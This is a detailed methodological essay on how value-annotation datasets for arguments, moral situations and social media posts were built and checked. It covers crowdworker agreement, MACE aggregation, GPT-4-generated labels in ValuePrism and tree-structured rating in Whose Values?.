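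The austerity argument from the 2022 collection illustrates the work. Workers saw instructions and example arguments at the top of the screen, along with explanations of unfamiliar terms where needed, such as the "996 overtime system" in some of the Chinese arguments, and three panels below.

In the first panel, the worker was asked to imagine someone arguing in favour of an austerity regime by saying, "An austerity regime will help to reduce the deficit of the country."

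The second panel asked about a single value, in this case whether this person, if asked "Why is that good?", might answer "Because it is good to have no debts." Here the answer is clearly yes. The panel also described the value with examples of what a matching argument might imply.

The third panel showed the worker's progress and allowed a quick look back at earlier answers. The worker pressed a key and went on to the next value. For example, "Because it is good to have a stable society" is a reasonable answer from a supporter of austerity. "Because it is good to have wealth" is less clear, since the speaker talks about owing less, not owning more. "Because it is good to be polite" doesn't fit. After 54 such questions, the worker moved on to another argument. Each worker got the values in a different random order, which stayed the same across arguments so that the worker could learn it.

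In the published data, the austerity argument has three values: have no debts, have a stable society, and be responsible. The rule that turns values into categories puts "have no debts" under "security: personal", so an argument about a government's deficit gets a label meant for the safety of the individual. The worker's answer was sensible; the problem is that the list has only one entry for debt and treats it as a matter of personal security. The 54 values are therefore useful alongside the 20 categories for anyone who wants to separate personal from societal security, a distinction that mattered in the immigration study that Schwartz and colleagues cite.

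Because the question uses the word "might", a worker could answer "yes" for any possible justification, even if it was not the best one or the one the speaker had in mind. An imaginative worker could do so a dozen times for almost any argument. The instructions discouraged this by stating that one to five values are typical and that workers should avoid choosing more than ten. The published frequencies add up to an average of about four values per argument, which probably reflects the instructions as well as the arguments.

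A worker can answer "no" either because the argument accepts a loss to a value or because the value is irrelevant to it. Kiesel and colleagues open their paper with the argument that social media is good for us because it makes life easier, although it might make people less polite. A worker would answer "yes" to "have a comfortable life" and "no" to "be polite", since politeness doesn't justify social media. The speaker considers politeness but is willing to give some of it up. Even so, "be polite" gets the same label, 0, as "have harmony with nature", which has nothing to do with the argument. On ValueNet's scale, politeness could have scored −1.

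Arguments against a conclusion, which make up 44% of the extended collection, require an extra step from the workers. One argues that rapists should not be tortured because many accusations in India are false and innocent people would suffer. "Why is that good?" makes little sense as a reply to that premise, so the worker has to ask why it would be good to spare the innocent. The published values for this argument include "be just", so the workers evidently did so.

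### About three seconds a question

Three workers answered 54 questions on each of 5,270 arguments, giving 853,740 answers, which Kiesel and colleagues round to 850,000. The second round added 774,360 answers, exactly the number that three workers would give for 4,780 arguments. However, the sources listed for the extended collection contain only 4,755 new arguments, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues don't account for the other 25.

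In the first round, workers took an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds per argument, or just under three seconds for each of the 54 questions, including the time spent reading the argument. Most of the questions need very little thought, so workers could still have considered the others carefully. For example, a worker who spent a second and a half on each of 44 clearly irrelevant values would have 94 seconds left for the other ten, or more than nine seconds each. The average doesn't show whether workers divided their time this way or rushed through every question.

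Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk needed at least 100 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 98% and a location in the United States, which served as evidence that they knew English. The team collected no other personal information. Each new worker could do only three tasks at first. After checking these by hand, the team rejected 154 submissions for ignoring the instructions and selected 27 people to do most of the work. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied the separate answers before they were merged and counted 39 annotators. The additional twelve may have taken part only in the trial stage.

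Workers earned an average of $8.12 an hour, 87 cents above the federal minimum wage. They also shared $65.65 in bonuses, which went mainly to those who wrote long comments. At that hourly rate, the labels for the first collection cost about $5,700 in wages. If the work was split evenly, each of the 27 workers labeled nearly 590 arguments in about 26 hours.

For the second round, the team invited the same 27 people back at the same pay, and 13 accepted. Three of them labelled each of the 4,780 arguments, so if they divided the work evenly, each person would have labelled about 1,100 arguments and answered nearly 60,000 questions. It helped that they already knew the 54 values, but about half of the extended collection depends on the judgment of these 13 people.

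### How far the workers agreed

In the first round, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.49 over the 54 values. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues give an overall figure of 0.41.

In the final labels, about 7.5% of argument-value pairs are positive. If the workers said "yes" about that often, an alpha of 0.49 means that when one worker says "yes" to a value, a second worker also says "yes" 53% of the time. With an alpha of 0.41, the chance is 45%. In both rounds, two workers would still have given the same answer to more than nine questions in ten, because nearly all the answers were "no".

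The agreement figures of 0.49 and 0.41 may not be directly comparable. The first is an average of the alphas for each value, while the second could have been calculated by pooling all the answers. The paper also doesn't specify whether 0.41 covers only the new arguments or the whole extended collection. If it covers the whole collection, agreement on the new arguments was probably even lower, because the older half would have raised the figure.

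Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the complexity of judging 54 values at once, and say that workers sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. This is plausible because the list includes pairs of similar values, such as "have a safe country" and "have a stable society", "be logical" and "have an objective view", and "be protecting the environment" and "have harmony with nature". A worker in a hurry could easily say "yes" to one of a pair and forget the other.

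Both members of each pair belong to the same category, so if workers mostly mix up such pairs, they should agree much better once their answers are grouped into the 20 categories. Neither paper reports alpha for the categories, but another team could calculate it because each worker's answers have survived, unlike ValueNet's. Some disagreements would remain. For example, Homayounirad and colleagues cite an argument that a multi-party system brings fresh ideas forward. One annotator linked it to universalism, and another linked it to achievement and personal security.

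The second paper gives no reason for the lower figure. Some of the new material was harder to read, because premises from the Future of Europe platform average 40 words, twice the length of the IBM ones. In the January 2023 preprint of the same paper, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) also report that some workers were confused by the religious and newspaper arguments, whose conclusions often refer to a value. But those two sources supplied only 359 of the new arguments, too few to explain much of the drop on their own.

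### How MACE merges three answers

Kiesel and colleagues merged the three answers with MACE, which Dirk Hovy and three co-authors published in 2013. MACE gives careless workers less weight, which matters on this task because someone who always pressed "no" would be right more than nine times out of ten.

MACE is based on a simple story about how an answer comes about. Each text has one true label. When a worker meets the text, one of two things happens:

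- the worker recognises the true label and reports it, or
- the worker guesses, following a personal habit such as "nearly always say no".

Each worker thus has two numbers: how often they report the true label, which is their reliability, and how often they say "yes" when they guess. Nobody knows these numbers or the true labels in advance, so the program estimates them together:

1. Start with rough values for every worker's reliability and guessing habit.
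2. Use these to calculate, for each text, how probable it is that the true label is "yes".
3. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the workers. Someone whose answers usually match the probable labels gets a higher reliability. The mismatches help to show the person's guessing habit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In an invented example of the second step, Ana, Ben and Carla have answered whether the austerity argument rests on "have no debts". Ana says "yes" and the others say "no". The program has already estimated the reliabilities and habits in the table.

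| Worker | Reports the true label | Says "yes" when guessing | Answer | Chance of this answer if the truth is "yes" | Chance of this answer if the truth is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 50% | Yes | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | No | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 |
| Carla | 20% | 10% | No | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 |

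If the truth is "yes", Ana must have reported it or guessed "yes" by luck, and Ben and Carla must both have guessed "no". The chance of all three answers is 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.72 = 0.274. If the truth is "no", the chance is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.041. Starting from even odds, the probability of "yes" is

0.274 / (0.274 + 0.041) = 0.87.

MACE labels the argument "yes", although two of the three workers said "no". It gives Carla's answer little weight because she says "no" to nearly everything and would probably have said it here even if the correct answer was "yes".

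The even odds at the start are the standard setting, and they matter a good deal for rare values. "Have no debts" applies to 5.5% of the arguments. If the calculation starts from that figure instead, the probability of "yes" is

(0.055 × 0.274) / (0.055 × 0.274 + 0.945 × 0.041) = 0.28,

and the label becomes "no". With even odds, a single trusted worker can more easily attach a rare value to an argument. Kiesel and colleagues don't mention changing the setting.

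They ran MACE separately for each value, so a worker could count as reliable on health and unreliable on reputation. This makes sense because people may well understand some values better than others, but it leaves little evidence of how reliable workers are on the rarest values. "Be neat and tidy" applies to about three arguments in a thousand, so a worker who labelled 590 arguments would have seen only about two that it applies to, far too few to show whether that person can recognise the value.

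MACE assumes that workers' guesses have nothing to do with the text, but the errors that Kiesel and colleagues describe depend on it closely. A worker who confuses a safe country with a stable society will make the same kind of error each time on arguments about crime and war. If two workers share the confusion, their labels agree, and MACE raises its reliability estimates for both. MACE doesn't compare the workers with an outside standard, so "reliable" means only that a worker tends to agree with the labels that the group's answers make probable.

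MACE's other limit is that it assumes one true label exists. The two annotators of the multi-party argument may both have read it carefully and seen different reasons to welcome fresh ideas, but MACE must treat at least one of them as having guessed. A worker who often applies a value to arguments in an unusual but defensible way will lose influence over every label for that value.

### Repairs by hand

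In the first collection, MACE assigned more than ten values to each of 48 arguments. The team corrected these themselves, keeping only the five to seven most prevalent values for each argument, the same limit that the instructions had set for workers. The correction changed less than 1% of the collection.

In the second round, one author, an expert on human values, reviewed 727 arguments on which workers had disagreed. According to the preprint, the team checked all the religious and newspaper arguments, plus any for which MACE's result was almost evenly split between "yes" and "no", and changed labels where necessary. The religious and newspaper arguments account for 359 of the 727. The other 368 make up about 8% of the new arguments from other sources.

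Neither version of the paper reports how many labels changed or mentions a second expert who repeated any of the work. It is therefore hard to tell how far the labels for the two sources reflect the workers' judgments and how far they reflect one expert's. This matters most when people use these sources as the team intended, to test models on unfamiliar material. A model is trained on labels that mostly come straight from MACE and tested on labels that an expert has reviewed, so a lower score could be partly due to the change of labeller.

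The arguments that received no value label suggest that the difference is real. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues print all 18 of them from the extended collection. Twelve come from The New York Times, five from the Nahj al-Balagha, and one from the 7,368 IBM arguments. Leaving them unlabeled is often reasonable. For example, one newspaper premise explains that the Pfizer vaccine has to stay on dry ice, which is a fact about storage and hardly an appeal to a value.

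The labeling of one of the five religious arguments is much harder to accept. Its conclusion is "We should be kind to everyone", and its premise is that we should be kind because other people are either brothers in religion or alike in creation. A speaker asked why that is good could surely answer that it is good to be loving, or to have equality, and both values are on the list. Perhaps the workers or the expert thought kindness in the conclusion did not count, and looked for some further value behind it. That would be the kind of confusion the preprint describes, and the review did not remove it in this case.

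### A misplaced decimal

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues publish a table of each value's frequency in each source. In the row for "have equality", the figure for the Conference on the Future of Europe is 0.019, which would mean that about 21 of the 1,098 arguments appeal to equality, but this is inconsistent with the row's total.

| Source | Arguments | Printed frequency | Implied number of arguments |
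|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 7,368 | 0.168 | 1,238 |
| Group Discussion Ideas | 399 | 0.216 | 86 |
| Zhihu | 100 | 0.090 | 9 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 279 | 0.011 | 3 |
| The New York Times | 80 | 0.088 | 7 |
| All six sources | 9,324 | 0.167 | 1,557 |

The other five sources in the table add up to 1,343 arguments. Subtracting this from 1,557 leaves 214 for the Future of Europe, and 214 / 1,098 is about 0.195. Rounding in the printed figures could put the result anywhere from roughly 0.189 to 0.201, but not near 0.019. If 0.019 were correct, the total in the table would have to be 0.146. Other rows add up correctly. For example, the same sum for "have a world at peace" gives 0.073, which matches the total in the table. Most likely, somebody mistyped a number that begins with 0.19 as 0.019.

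The released labels can show whether the printed frequency or the total is right. Webis' *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset*, the team's own release page, describes files with a 1 or a 0 for each of the 54 values, and every argument from the Future of Europe has an identifier that begins with E. Counting the 1s for "have equality" among those arguments should give about 21 if the frequency is right and about 214 if the total is right.

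The figure of 0.019 for "have equality" already appears in the 2023 preprint, and by 2024 it was also used in the discussion of results, where Mirzakhmedova and colleagues point to a "strong contrast" between "have equality" and "be just" among the Future of Europe arguments. Since "be just" is at 0.232, justice would be twelve times as common as equality. If the figure for equality is 0.195 instead, equality is nearly as common as justice, and it appears slightly more often in the platform's arguments than in the IBM arguments.

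## ValuePrism and labels written by GPT-4

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023; published at AAAI in 2024) introduced ValuePrism, a dataset of about 218,000 labels for 31,000 short situations. GPT-4 wrote all of the labels, and workers then judged a tenth of them. For ValueNet and the ValueEval collection, by contrast, paid workers supplied the answers, and a vote or a statistical model merged them.

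The team was interested in value pluralism, the view that several values can all be correct and still conflict. For each situation, they wanted a list of considerations people might weigh. They used the lists to train Kaleido, a smaller model that suggests and rates values for new situations.

### From 1.3 million queries to 31,000 situations

The situations come from the public demo of Delphi, a model trained to pass moral judgment on whatever users typed in. Users had agreed to let researchers record and use their queries. Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million queries submitted between 2021 and 2023 and kept about 31,000.

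1. Flan-T5, an openly available language model, removed queries that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality. It worked from a few examples that the team had chosen.
2. A keyword search removed questions.
3. Flan-T5 also flagged toxic and sexually explicit content, which made up an outsize share of the queries. The team took 95% of its situations from the milder material and drew the other 5% at random from the rest.

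Reducing the offensive content made the wording more varied. The ratio of distinct two-word sequences to the length of the dataset rose from 0.23 to 0.36.

Many of the remaining situations look like attempts to test a machine that makes moral judgments. When the team grouped similar situations, the largest group by far contained 732 situations about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Other groups were about killing or saving mosquitoes (77), killing a bear (68), the trolley problem (68) and lying to friends to protect their feelings (62). One user asked about killing a potato to save a frog. Unlike the confessions and quarrels in ValueNet, users probably invented many of these cases, so ValuePrism isn't a fair sample of daily life either.

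The repetition also affects testing. The team put 80% of the situations in the training data and split the rest between validation and test data. The paper doesn't mention keeping similar situations in the same split, as the ValueEval team did with arguments that share a conclusion. If the bread thefts were spread evenly, a model would train on nearly 600 of them and be tested on about 70 more.

### What GPT-4 wrote about one situation

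Between May and July 2023, the team sent GPT-4 each situation with the same instructions. The instructions defined values as goods or ideals that people pursue, rights as claims people have against others or society, and duties as obligations people owe. The team asked for "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", including opposing ones. For each value, right or duty it listed, GPT-4 had to write one to three sentences of explanation and mark whether the entry supports the action, opposes it or could do either.

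One user typed "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital". GPT-4 produced eight entries for it, close to the average of seven.

| Kind | Entry | Valence | Explanation, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Safety | Opposes | Speeding makes an accident more likely |
| Value | Well-being | Supports | The wife may need urgent treatment |
| Value | Respect for the law | Opposes | Living in society means obeying traffic laws |
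| Right | Right to access healthcare | Supports | The wife has a right to timely care |
| Right | Right to safety | Opposes | Other road users have a right not to be endangered |
| Duty | Duty to protect one's family | Supports | A husband or wife must see to the other's safety |
| Duty | Duty to obey the law | Opposes | Citizens must keep to the speed limit |
| Duty | Duty to drive responsibly | Opposes | Drivers must respect the safety of others |

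Five entries oppose the action and three support it, but these totals are little help in deciding whether the husband should speed. The danger to other people appears three times, as a value, a right and a duty, and the law appears twice, so adding up the valences counts both concerns more than once.

The "either" answer is useful for situations that leave out a decisive fact. GPT-4 marked honesty as "either" for "Using your friend's coupon for a purchase", because the purchase is honest if the friend agreed to it and dishonest otherwise. ValueNet's workers had no such option, so they would have had to guess whether the friend had agreed or label honesty as unrelated.

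Under these instructions, an entry means that somebody might raise the consideration. This is closer to ValueEval's question about what a speaker "might" answer than to ValueNet's question about effects. The valence, however, works much like ValueNet's +1 and −1.

### 4,200 values instead of ten

GPT-4 could name the considerations as it liked, so ValuePrism has no fixed list of categories.

| Kind | Entries | Distinct names | Average per situation |
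|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

Open-ended value names can preserve a conflict that would be lost with a fixed list. Sorensen and colleagues give the example "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", where honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in its favor. Both belong to benevolence on Schwartz's list, so a ValueNet worker would have to give one answer for both.

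The drawback is that one consideration can appear in the dataset under many names, such as "duty of honesty", "duty to be honest", "duty to be truthful" and "duty to tell the truth". A researcher who counts only one of these will underestimate how often honesty comes up. To compare ValuePrism with surveys based on Schwartz's theory, a researcher first has to assign thousands of names to Schwartz's categories, which amounts to another round of labelling.

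*The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) reports that people who design technology around users' values generally prefer to gather those values from the people concerned, because predefined values are abstract and don't carry over well between groups and contexts. ValuePrism avoids a predefined list, but its value names came from GPT-4 rather than from the people concerned. The procedure in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) is closer to what these designers prefer, because participants write down and rank three to five principles of their own on a topic before they see any list of values to choose from.

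### Why the team used GPT-4

Sorensen and colleagues give breadth as their main reason for using GPT-4. They found, anecdotally, that their own lists were more accurate but GPT-4's were often more complete. They also argue that "solution verification is often easier than solution generation", so people's effort is better spent on checking.

The team also used GPT-4 because they considered it prohibitively expensive to have crowd workers write a dataset of this size. GPT-4's output cost $1,043.80 in total, or about half a cent per entry. If a worker took ten minutes per situation to think of seven considerations and explain each one, 31,000 situations would cost $77,500 at $15 an hour, and only one person would have considered each situation.

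Another argument for using GPT-4 is consistency, and *Value FULCRA* (2023) provides some evidence for it. Three people and GPT-4 labelled 200 items with values from Schwartz's theory. Two runs of GPT-4 with the same prompt were more than 80% consistent. With different prompts, GPT-4's consistency was around 0.65 for the third level of labels and 0.72 for the second, which was similar to or higher than the consistency among the three people.

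However, a consistent model can make the same mistake each time. GPT-4 is effectively the only annotator of ValuePrism, so if it tends to overlook some consideration in situations about families, for example, the same gap will appear throughout the dataset. The second round of ValueEval depended on only 13 people, but their individual habits could partly cancel out.

### What the workers had to approve

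To check the labels, Sorensen and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three workers each reviewed GPT-4's output for about 3,000 situations, or roughly 22,000 entries. They saw each entry with its explanation and answered two questions:

- "This output is good (relevant, sensible, and reasonable). Yes or no?"
- "This output supports the action. Yes or no?" (with "opposes" or "either" where GPT-4 had given that answer)

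The instructions set a low standard for "reasonable": "Even if you disagree with the explanation, could someone else find it reasonable?" Workers also had to judge the valence from the explanation, so the second question mainly tests whether GPT-4's label fits GPT-4's own explanation.

Below the values, rights and duties were tick boxes for anything missing, each with a space for a few words.

The study cost $4,680, or about 52 cents each time a worker reviewed a situation. The team aimed for average pay of at least $15 to $25 an hour. To earn $15 an hour at 52 cents a review, a worker had to read seven explanations and answer 14 questions in about two minutes. To earn $25, they had to finish in about 75 seconds. If the total includes the platform's fees, workers had to be even faster to earn these amounts.

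The team monitored how long workers spent on the task. The paper doesn't report a qualification test for this study, or hidden questions with known answers like those in ValueNet. The instructions told workers not to worry if they found no bad examples, since "it might just be the luck of the draw". This was fair to honest workers, who might otherwise have felt obliged to find faults, but it also let careless workers know that approving everything would look normal.

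GPT-4 wrote each entry for half a cent, while a single worker's check of an entry cost about seven cents. At that rate, checking every entry in ValuePrism three times would have cost nearly $47,000. Workers in this study therefore did not check the labels in the other nine tenths of the dataset.

### What the 91% measures

All three workers accepted 91% of the entries and 87% of the valences. Workers accepted the entry in 97% of individual answers and the valence in 95%.

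These figures fit together in a revealing way. If each worker had rejected 3% of the entries purely at random, all three would have accepted

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.913,

or 91%. The same sum for the valences gives 86%, just below the 87% that the team found. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 for the entries and 0.12 for the valences, so workers who rejected something seldom rejected the same thing.

Sorensen and colleagues attribute the low kappas to skewed data, since nearly every answer was "yes", but kappa can be high even when data are skewed. In *RSI-Prime* (2026), a study about training models to train other models, two annotators audited 400 decision records. In that audit, 97.5% of the quality assessments were accepted, almost the same rate as in ValuePrism, but kappa was 0.87 because the annotators mostly objected to the same records.

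It is possible to work out how many bad entries ValuePrism's figures leave room for. Assume that workers always reject a bad entry and occasionally reject a good one by accident. Let *b* be the share of bad entries and *s* the chance of such an accident. A worker then rejects 3% of all entries:

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *s* = 0.03.

A kappa of 0.04 implies that two workers both reject an entry about 0.21% of the time (0.03² + 0.04 × 0.03 × 0.97), so

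*b* + (1 − *b*) × *s*² = 0.0021.

Solving the two equations gives a *b* of about 0.0012, or roughly one bad entry in 800. The published figures are consistent with GPT-4 making almost no mistakes by the standard in the instructions, but also with workers overlooking most of its mistakes.

One of the team's printed examples, in which somebody gives a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf, suggests that the standard was easy to meet. GPT-4 listed the right to education as opposing the gift because the speaker might not improve the pupils' education. But a useless gift doesn't affect the pupils' right to education, so "opposes" seems too strong. A worker could still accept the entry, since somebody might find the thought reasonable. The 91% is therefore best read as the share of entries that three people found plausible when shown an argument for them.

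### What the workers did not suggest

Workers suggested missing items 0.35% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues took this to mean that people could not easily think of anything GPT-4 had missed. Sorensen (2025) repeats the figure and this interpretation in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*.

The figure could also reflect how little reason workers had to make suggestions. Ticking the box was optional and meant extra thinking and typing. The paper mentions no extra pay for it, whereas ValueEval's bonuses went mainly to workers who wrote long comments.

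Omissions are easy to find in the team's own examples. For "Marrying a woman with a nice personality", GPT-4 listed happiness, compatibility, respect, autonomy and a duty to family, but not love. A worker could accept all five entries without noticing that love was missing, because each question is about an entry GPT-4 had already listed.

Two other results in the same paper also suggest that the lists have gaps. In a separate study, Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people from varied backgrounds directly whether they had a perspective that the entries did not represent, and they said yes 30% of the time. That figure overstates the gaps, since many people wrote only "yes" or gave an opinion that was not a value, right or duty, but it is more than 80 times the rate from the optional boxes. The team also asked people to compare GPT-4's lists with longer ones, of about 11 entries, from a version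 of Kaleido. People chose the Kaleido lists as having better coverage 86% of the time, although they may favour a longer list whatever it contains.

The best evidence for broad coverage comes from a test of the dataset as a whole. The team extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found a match in ValuePrism for 40 of them. Some of the matches are loose, such as "the right to freedom" for a right to an international order in which human rights can be realised. The one right reported as having no match protects people from interference with their privacy, but "right to privacy" does appear in ValuePrism, in an example about declaring income for tax, so coverage may be slightly better than reported. However, the test shows only that a right appears somewhere among 218,000 entries, not that it appears in the situations where it matters.

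*RSI-Prime* states that its audit can't estimate how many decisions the records left out, because annotators reviewed only existing records. The main ValuePrism questions have the same limit, so they can measure the precision of GPT-4's lists but not their recall.

### Producing labels and approving them

High approval doesn't show that people would have chosen these labels themselves. Workers who approve labels only have to decide whether a suggestion is acceptable, without searching for labels of their own, and several different sets of labels might be acceptable for the same text.

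*Value FULCRA* comes closest to testing the difference with value labels. Its three annotators first labelled from scratch, then revised labels generated by GPT-4, and they agreed with one another much more in the second round. The paper presents this as evidence that GPT-4's labels are valid, and the annotators did find many of them reasonable. But agreement would also rise if all three left most of the suggestions unchanged. With three annotators and no group that worked without suggestions in the second round, the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

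*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes from a fixed list, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from a language model, either as text or as highlighted options. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

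Annotators who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. They were also more confident in their work, but no faster. On the New York conversations, unaided annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with suggestions took between 66 and 91. They may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

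Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason the suggestions changed people's labels. Schroeder and colleagues included questions to check that annotators understood the task, and in the New York experiment people with suggestions did not fail them significantly more often than people without. Annotators can evidently understand a task and still be swayed by a plausible answer. The language models' measured performance also rose significantly when the team scored them against labels from people who had seen suggestions.

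The effect was measured on themes in conversations, so its size may differ for values. ValuePrism's workers could well have been easier to sway, because they saw an explanation with every suggestion and could not replace a label with a better one. Their answers were used to evaluate the labels, and the paper doesn't describe using them to change any. If the workers were swayed, the reported quality is too high, but the labels themselves were not made worse.

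Recognising a label can also be a legitimate kind of judgment. Someone who would never have thought of a "right to access healthcare" may see at once that it matters to the speeding husband. Recognition is a sensible test of whether an entry belongs in a dataset of considerations people might weigh, but a poor test of which considerations they notice by themselves. To measure that, a team could ask people to list their own considerations for a few hundred situations before showing them GPT-4's. Sorensen and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

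### Values borrowed from other situations

Kaleido also had to learn which values are irrelevant to a situation, but GPT-4 had listed only relevant ones. Sorensen and colleagues created irrelevant examples automatically by pairing situations with entries that GPT-4 had written for other situations. They labeled these pairs "no" and all of GPT-4's original pairs "yes". The 437,000 relevance examples are split about evenly between the two labels.

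This often works well. For example, few people would dispute the "no" label that pairs punctuality with "Making dinner that I like but nobody else does". But such examples are much easier than ValueNet's "unrelated" scenarios, most of which contain a word associated with the value. A model can learn to reject punctuality in the dinner example without learning to recognise a borderline case.

Some values borrowed from other situations will be relevant. GPT-4 did not list "love" for the marriage example, so if the team's program happened to draw it from another situation and pair it with that example, the training data would wrongly mark love as irrelevant to marriage. The same risk arises when someone fills the gaps in ValueNet with "unrelated", but in ValuePrism it is built into the training data.

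Open-ended names add to the problem because the same value can appear under several names. GPT-4 listed a "duty to obey the law" for the speeding husband. The dataset also contains a "duty to follow the law" and a "duty to abide by the law", and if the program drew one of those as a negative, the same duty would be labeled both relevant and irrelevant to the same situation. The paper doesn't mention a check for synonyms or specify whether common entries were more likely to be drawn than rare ones. If they were, broad values such as well-being and respect would often appear among the negatives, even though they matter in many situations.

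If one in ten borrowed entries is relevant, about 22,000 of the "no" labels are wrong, which is 5% of all the relevance examples. The paper gives no estimate of the true share.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this training teaches Kaleido to predict something closer to whether GPT-4 would have produced a value than whether people would find it relevant. They found a weak correlation, between 0.25 and 0.31, between the model's relevance scores and people's judgments of about 700 entries. But those entries came from 100 situations, about seven for each, which suggests that GPT-4 had generated all of them for those situations. If so, nobody judged the borrowed entries. Mixing a few hundred of these into the workers' task would have shown how many of the "no" labels are wrong, and whether workers who approved 97% of GPT-4's entries would reject a value that plainly didn't belong.

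## Social media posts rated by more than a thousand people

*Whose Values?* keeps every rater's answer, whereas ValueNet, the ValueEval collection and ValuePrism each give a text one final label for a value. The team behind *Whose Values?* expects careful readers to see different values in the same post and wants to predict which values each person will see. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) first circulated the study as *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts*, and it appeared in May 2026 at ICWSM, a conference on social media research. The analysis covers 1,079 people who rated 5,211 posts from X (formerly Twitter) on Schwartz's 19 values.

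One post reads "Not all disabilities are visible!" All its raters saw a strong expression of universal concern, and none saw tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others by appearance, while others saw little humility in it.

### Choosing posts from real feeds

In May 2024, the team recruited 281 X users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The team used quotas to match the group to the US population on age, ethnicity, gender and party, but fell 17 people short of the quota for those aged 55 and over. Each user installed a browser extension that copied posts from two feeds, one chosen by X's algorithm and one from accounts the user follows. Of the 265,442 posts collected, 142,652 were distinct public posts in English that the team could show with their context.

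GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, then removed the 37% of posts it classified as hard to understand, removed sexual and violent material, and scored the rest from 0 to 6 on each value. For each user and each value, the team looked for a post from that user's feeds that had scored at least 4 on that value, which produced 5,227 posts.

The posts come from real feeds, but the selection deliberately includes more posts with rare values and fewer with no clear value. So although Epstein and colleagues call the posts "representative of real users' feeds", the dataset can't show how often a value such as tradition comes up on X.

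People's ratings later supported GPT-4o's choices for 18 of the 19 values. For example, posts chosen for the preservation of nature averaged 3.08 on that value, against 0.47 for other posts. The exception was humility, at 1.43 against 1.35, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter for hard-to-understand posts was less reliable, matching the majority view of three researchers only 70% of the time on a balanced test sample.

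### The raters and access to their answers

The raters were a second group of Americans from Prolific. Of the 1,276 who started, 1,123 finished, and the team kept the 1,079 who had complete ratings for all 30 of their posts. The team assigned posts at random. The median post had six raters, and 16 of the 5,227 posts had no ratings in the final data.

Raters had a median age of 45. About 61% were white, 51% were women, 30% leaned Democrat and 29% leaned Republican. The team also recorded how strongly each rater personally held the 19 values, and invited raters to explain their answers. Raters earned $15 an hour for about an hour's work.

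Each person supplied less than a thousandth of the ratings, so no one person's habits could shape the dataset as much as they could in ValueEval, whose second round had 13 workers. But each person rated 30 posts, which is fairly little evidence of how any one of them interprets values.

The team removed identifying details and shares the data case by case, under an agreement, to protect participants' privacy. The records link people's politics and personal values to their answers, and the posts come from other participants' feeds. The prompts and code are public.

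### A tree of questions

Asking about all 19 values for 30 posts would take 570 answers. To shorten the work, the team arranged the values in a tree.

1. The rater decides whether the post emphasizes outcomes for oneself, or outcomes for others and established institutions.
2. The rater marks the most relevant groups on that side. The "self" side has three: success and satisfaction, security and image management, and fulfillment and autonomy. The "others" side has two: conformity and tradition, and compassion and environmental stewardship.
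3. The rater scores the values in the marked groups from 0 to 6. Under compassion and environmental stewardship, these are caring, dependability, universal concern, tolerance, nature and humility.

A rater who marks only the compassion group makes two choices and gives six scores, or eight answers instead of 19. Thirty such posts require 240 answers, whereas ValueEval's flat list of 54 questions would have required 1,620. If a post seems to involve every group, the rater makes three choices and gives all 19 scores, for 22 answers.

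A group of values counts as relevant whether the post supports or opposes it, and the scores don't show which. A post that mocks a religious custom can score as high on tradition as one that celebrates it. The team also replaced some of Schwartz's terms with everyday words, such as "respect" for interpersonal conformity and "responsibility" for dependability. These words are easier to understand but broader, so raters who rely on them instead of the definitions beside them will probably apply them too often.

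### What the tree can hide

Raters never see the values in groups they leave unmarked, so those values effectively score 0. Suppose a rater marks a relevant group 90% of the time at each of the two upper levels. The rater then sees a relevant value 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If two raters make independent mistakes at this rate, both see it 66% of the time.

The tree can also turn a small difference in emphasis into a large disagreement. In one post, an American football player publicly thanks his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw caring and dependability, explaining that "it's important to thank those who inspire us", while another saw achievement because the story "is about his success".

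Suppose both raters see caring and achievement in a post. On a flat list, the first scores caring 4 and achievement 3, the second does the reverse, and both score every other value 0. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two people rank the values, is then 0.99. In the tree, the first rater might mark only "others" and the second only "self". The first then can't score achievement, the second can't score caring, and the correlation drops to −0.06.

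The published results don't show how often this happens. The instruction to follow every marked branch should help, but words like "emphasize" and "most relevant" encourage raters to pick the main theme and leave out the rest.

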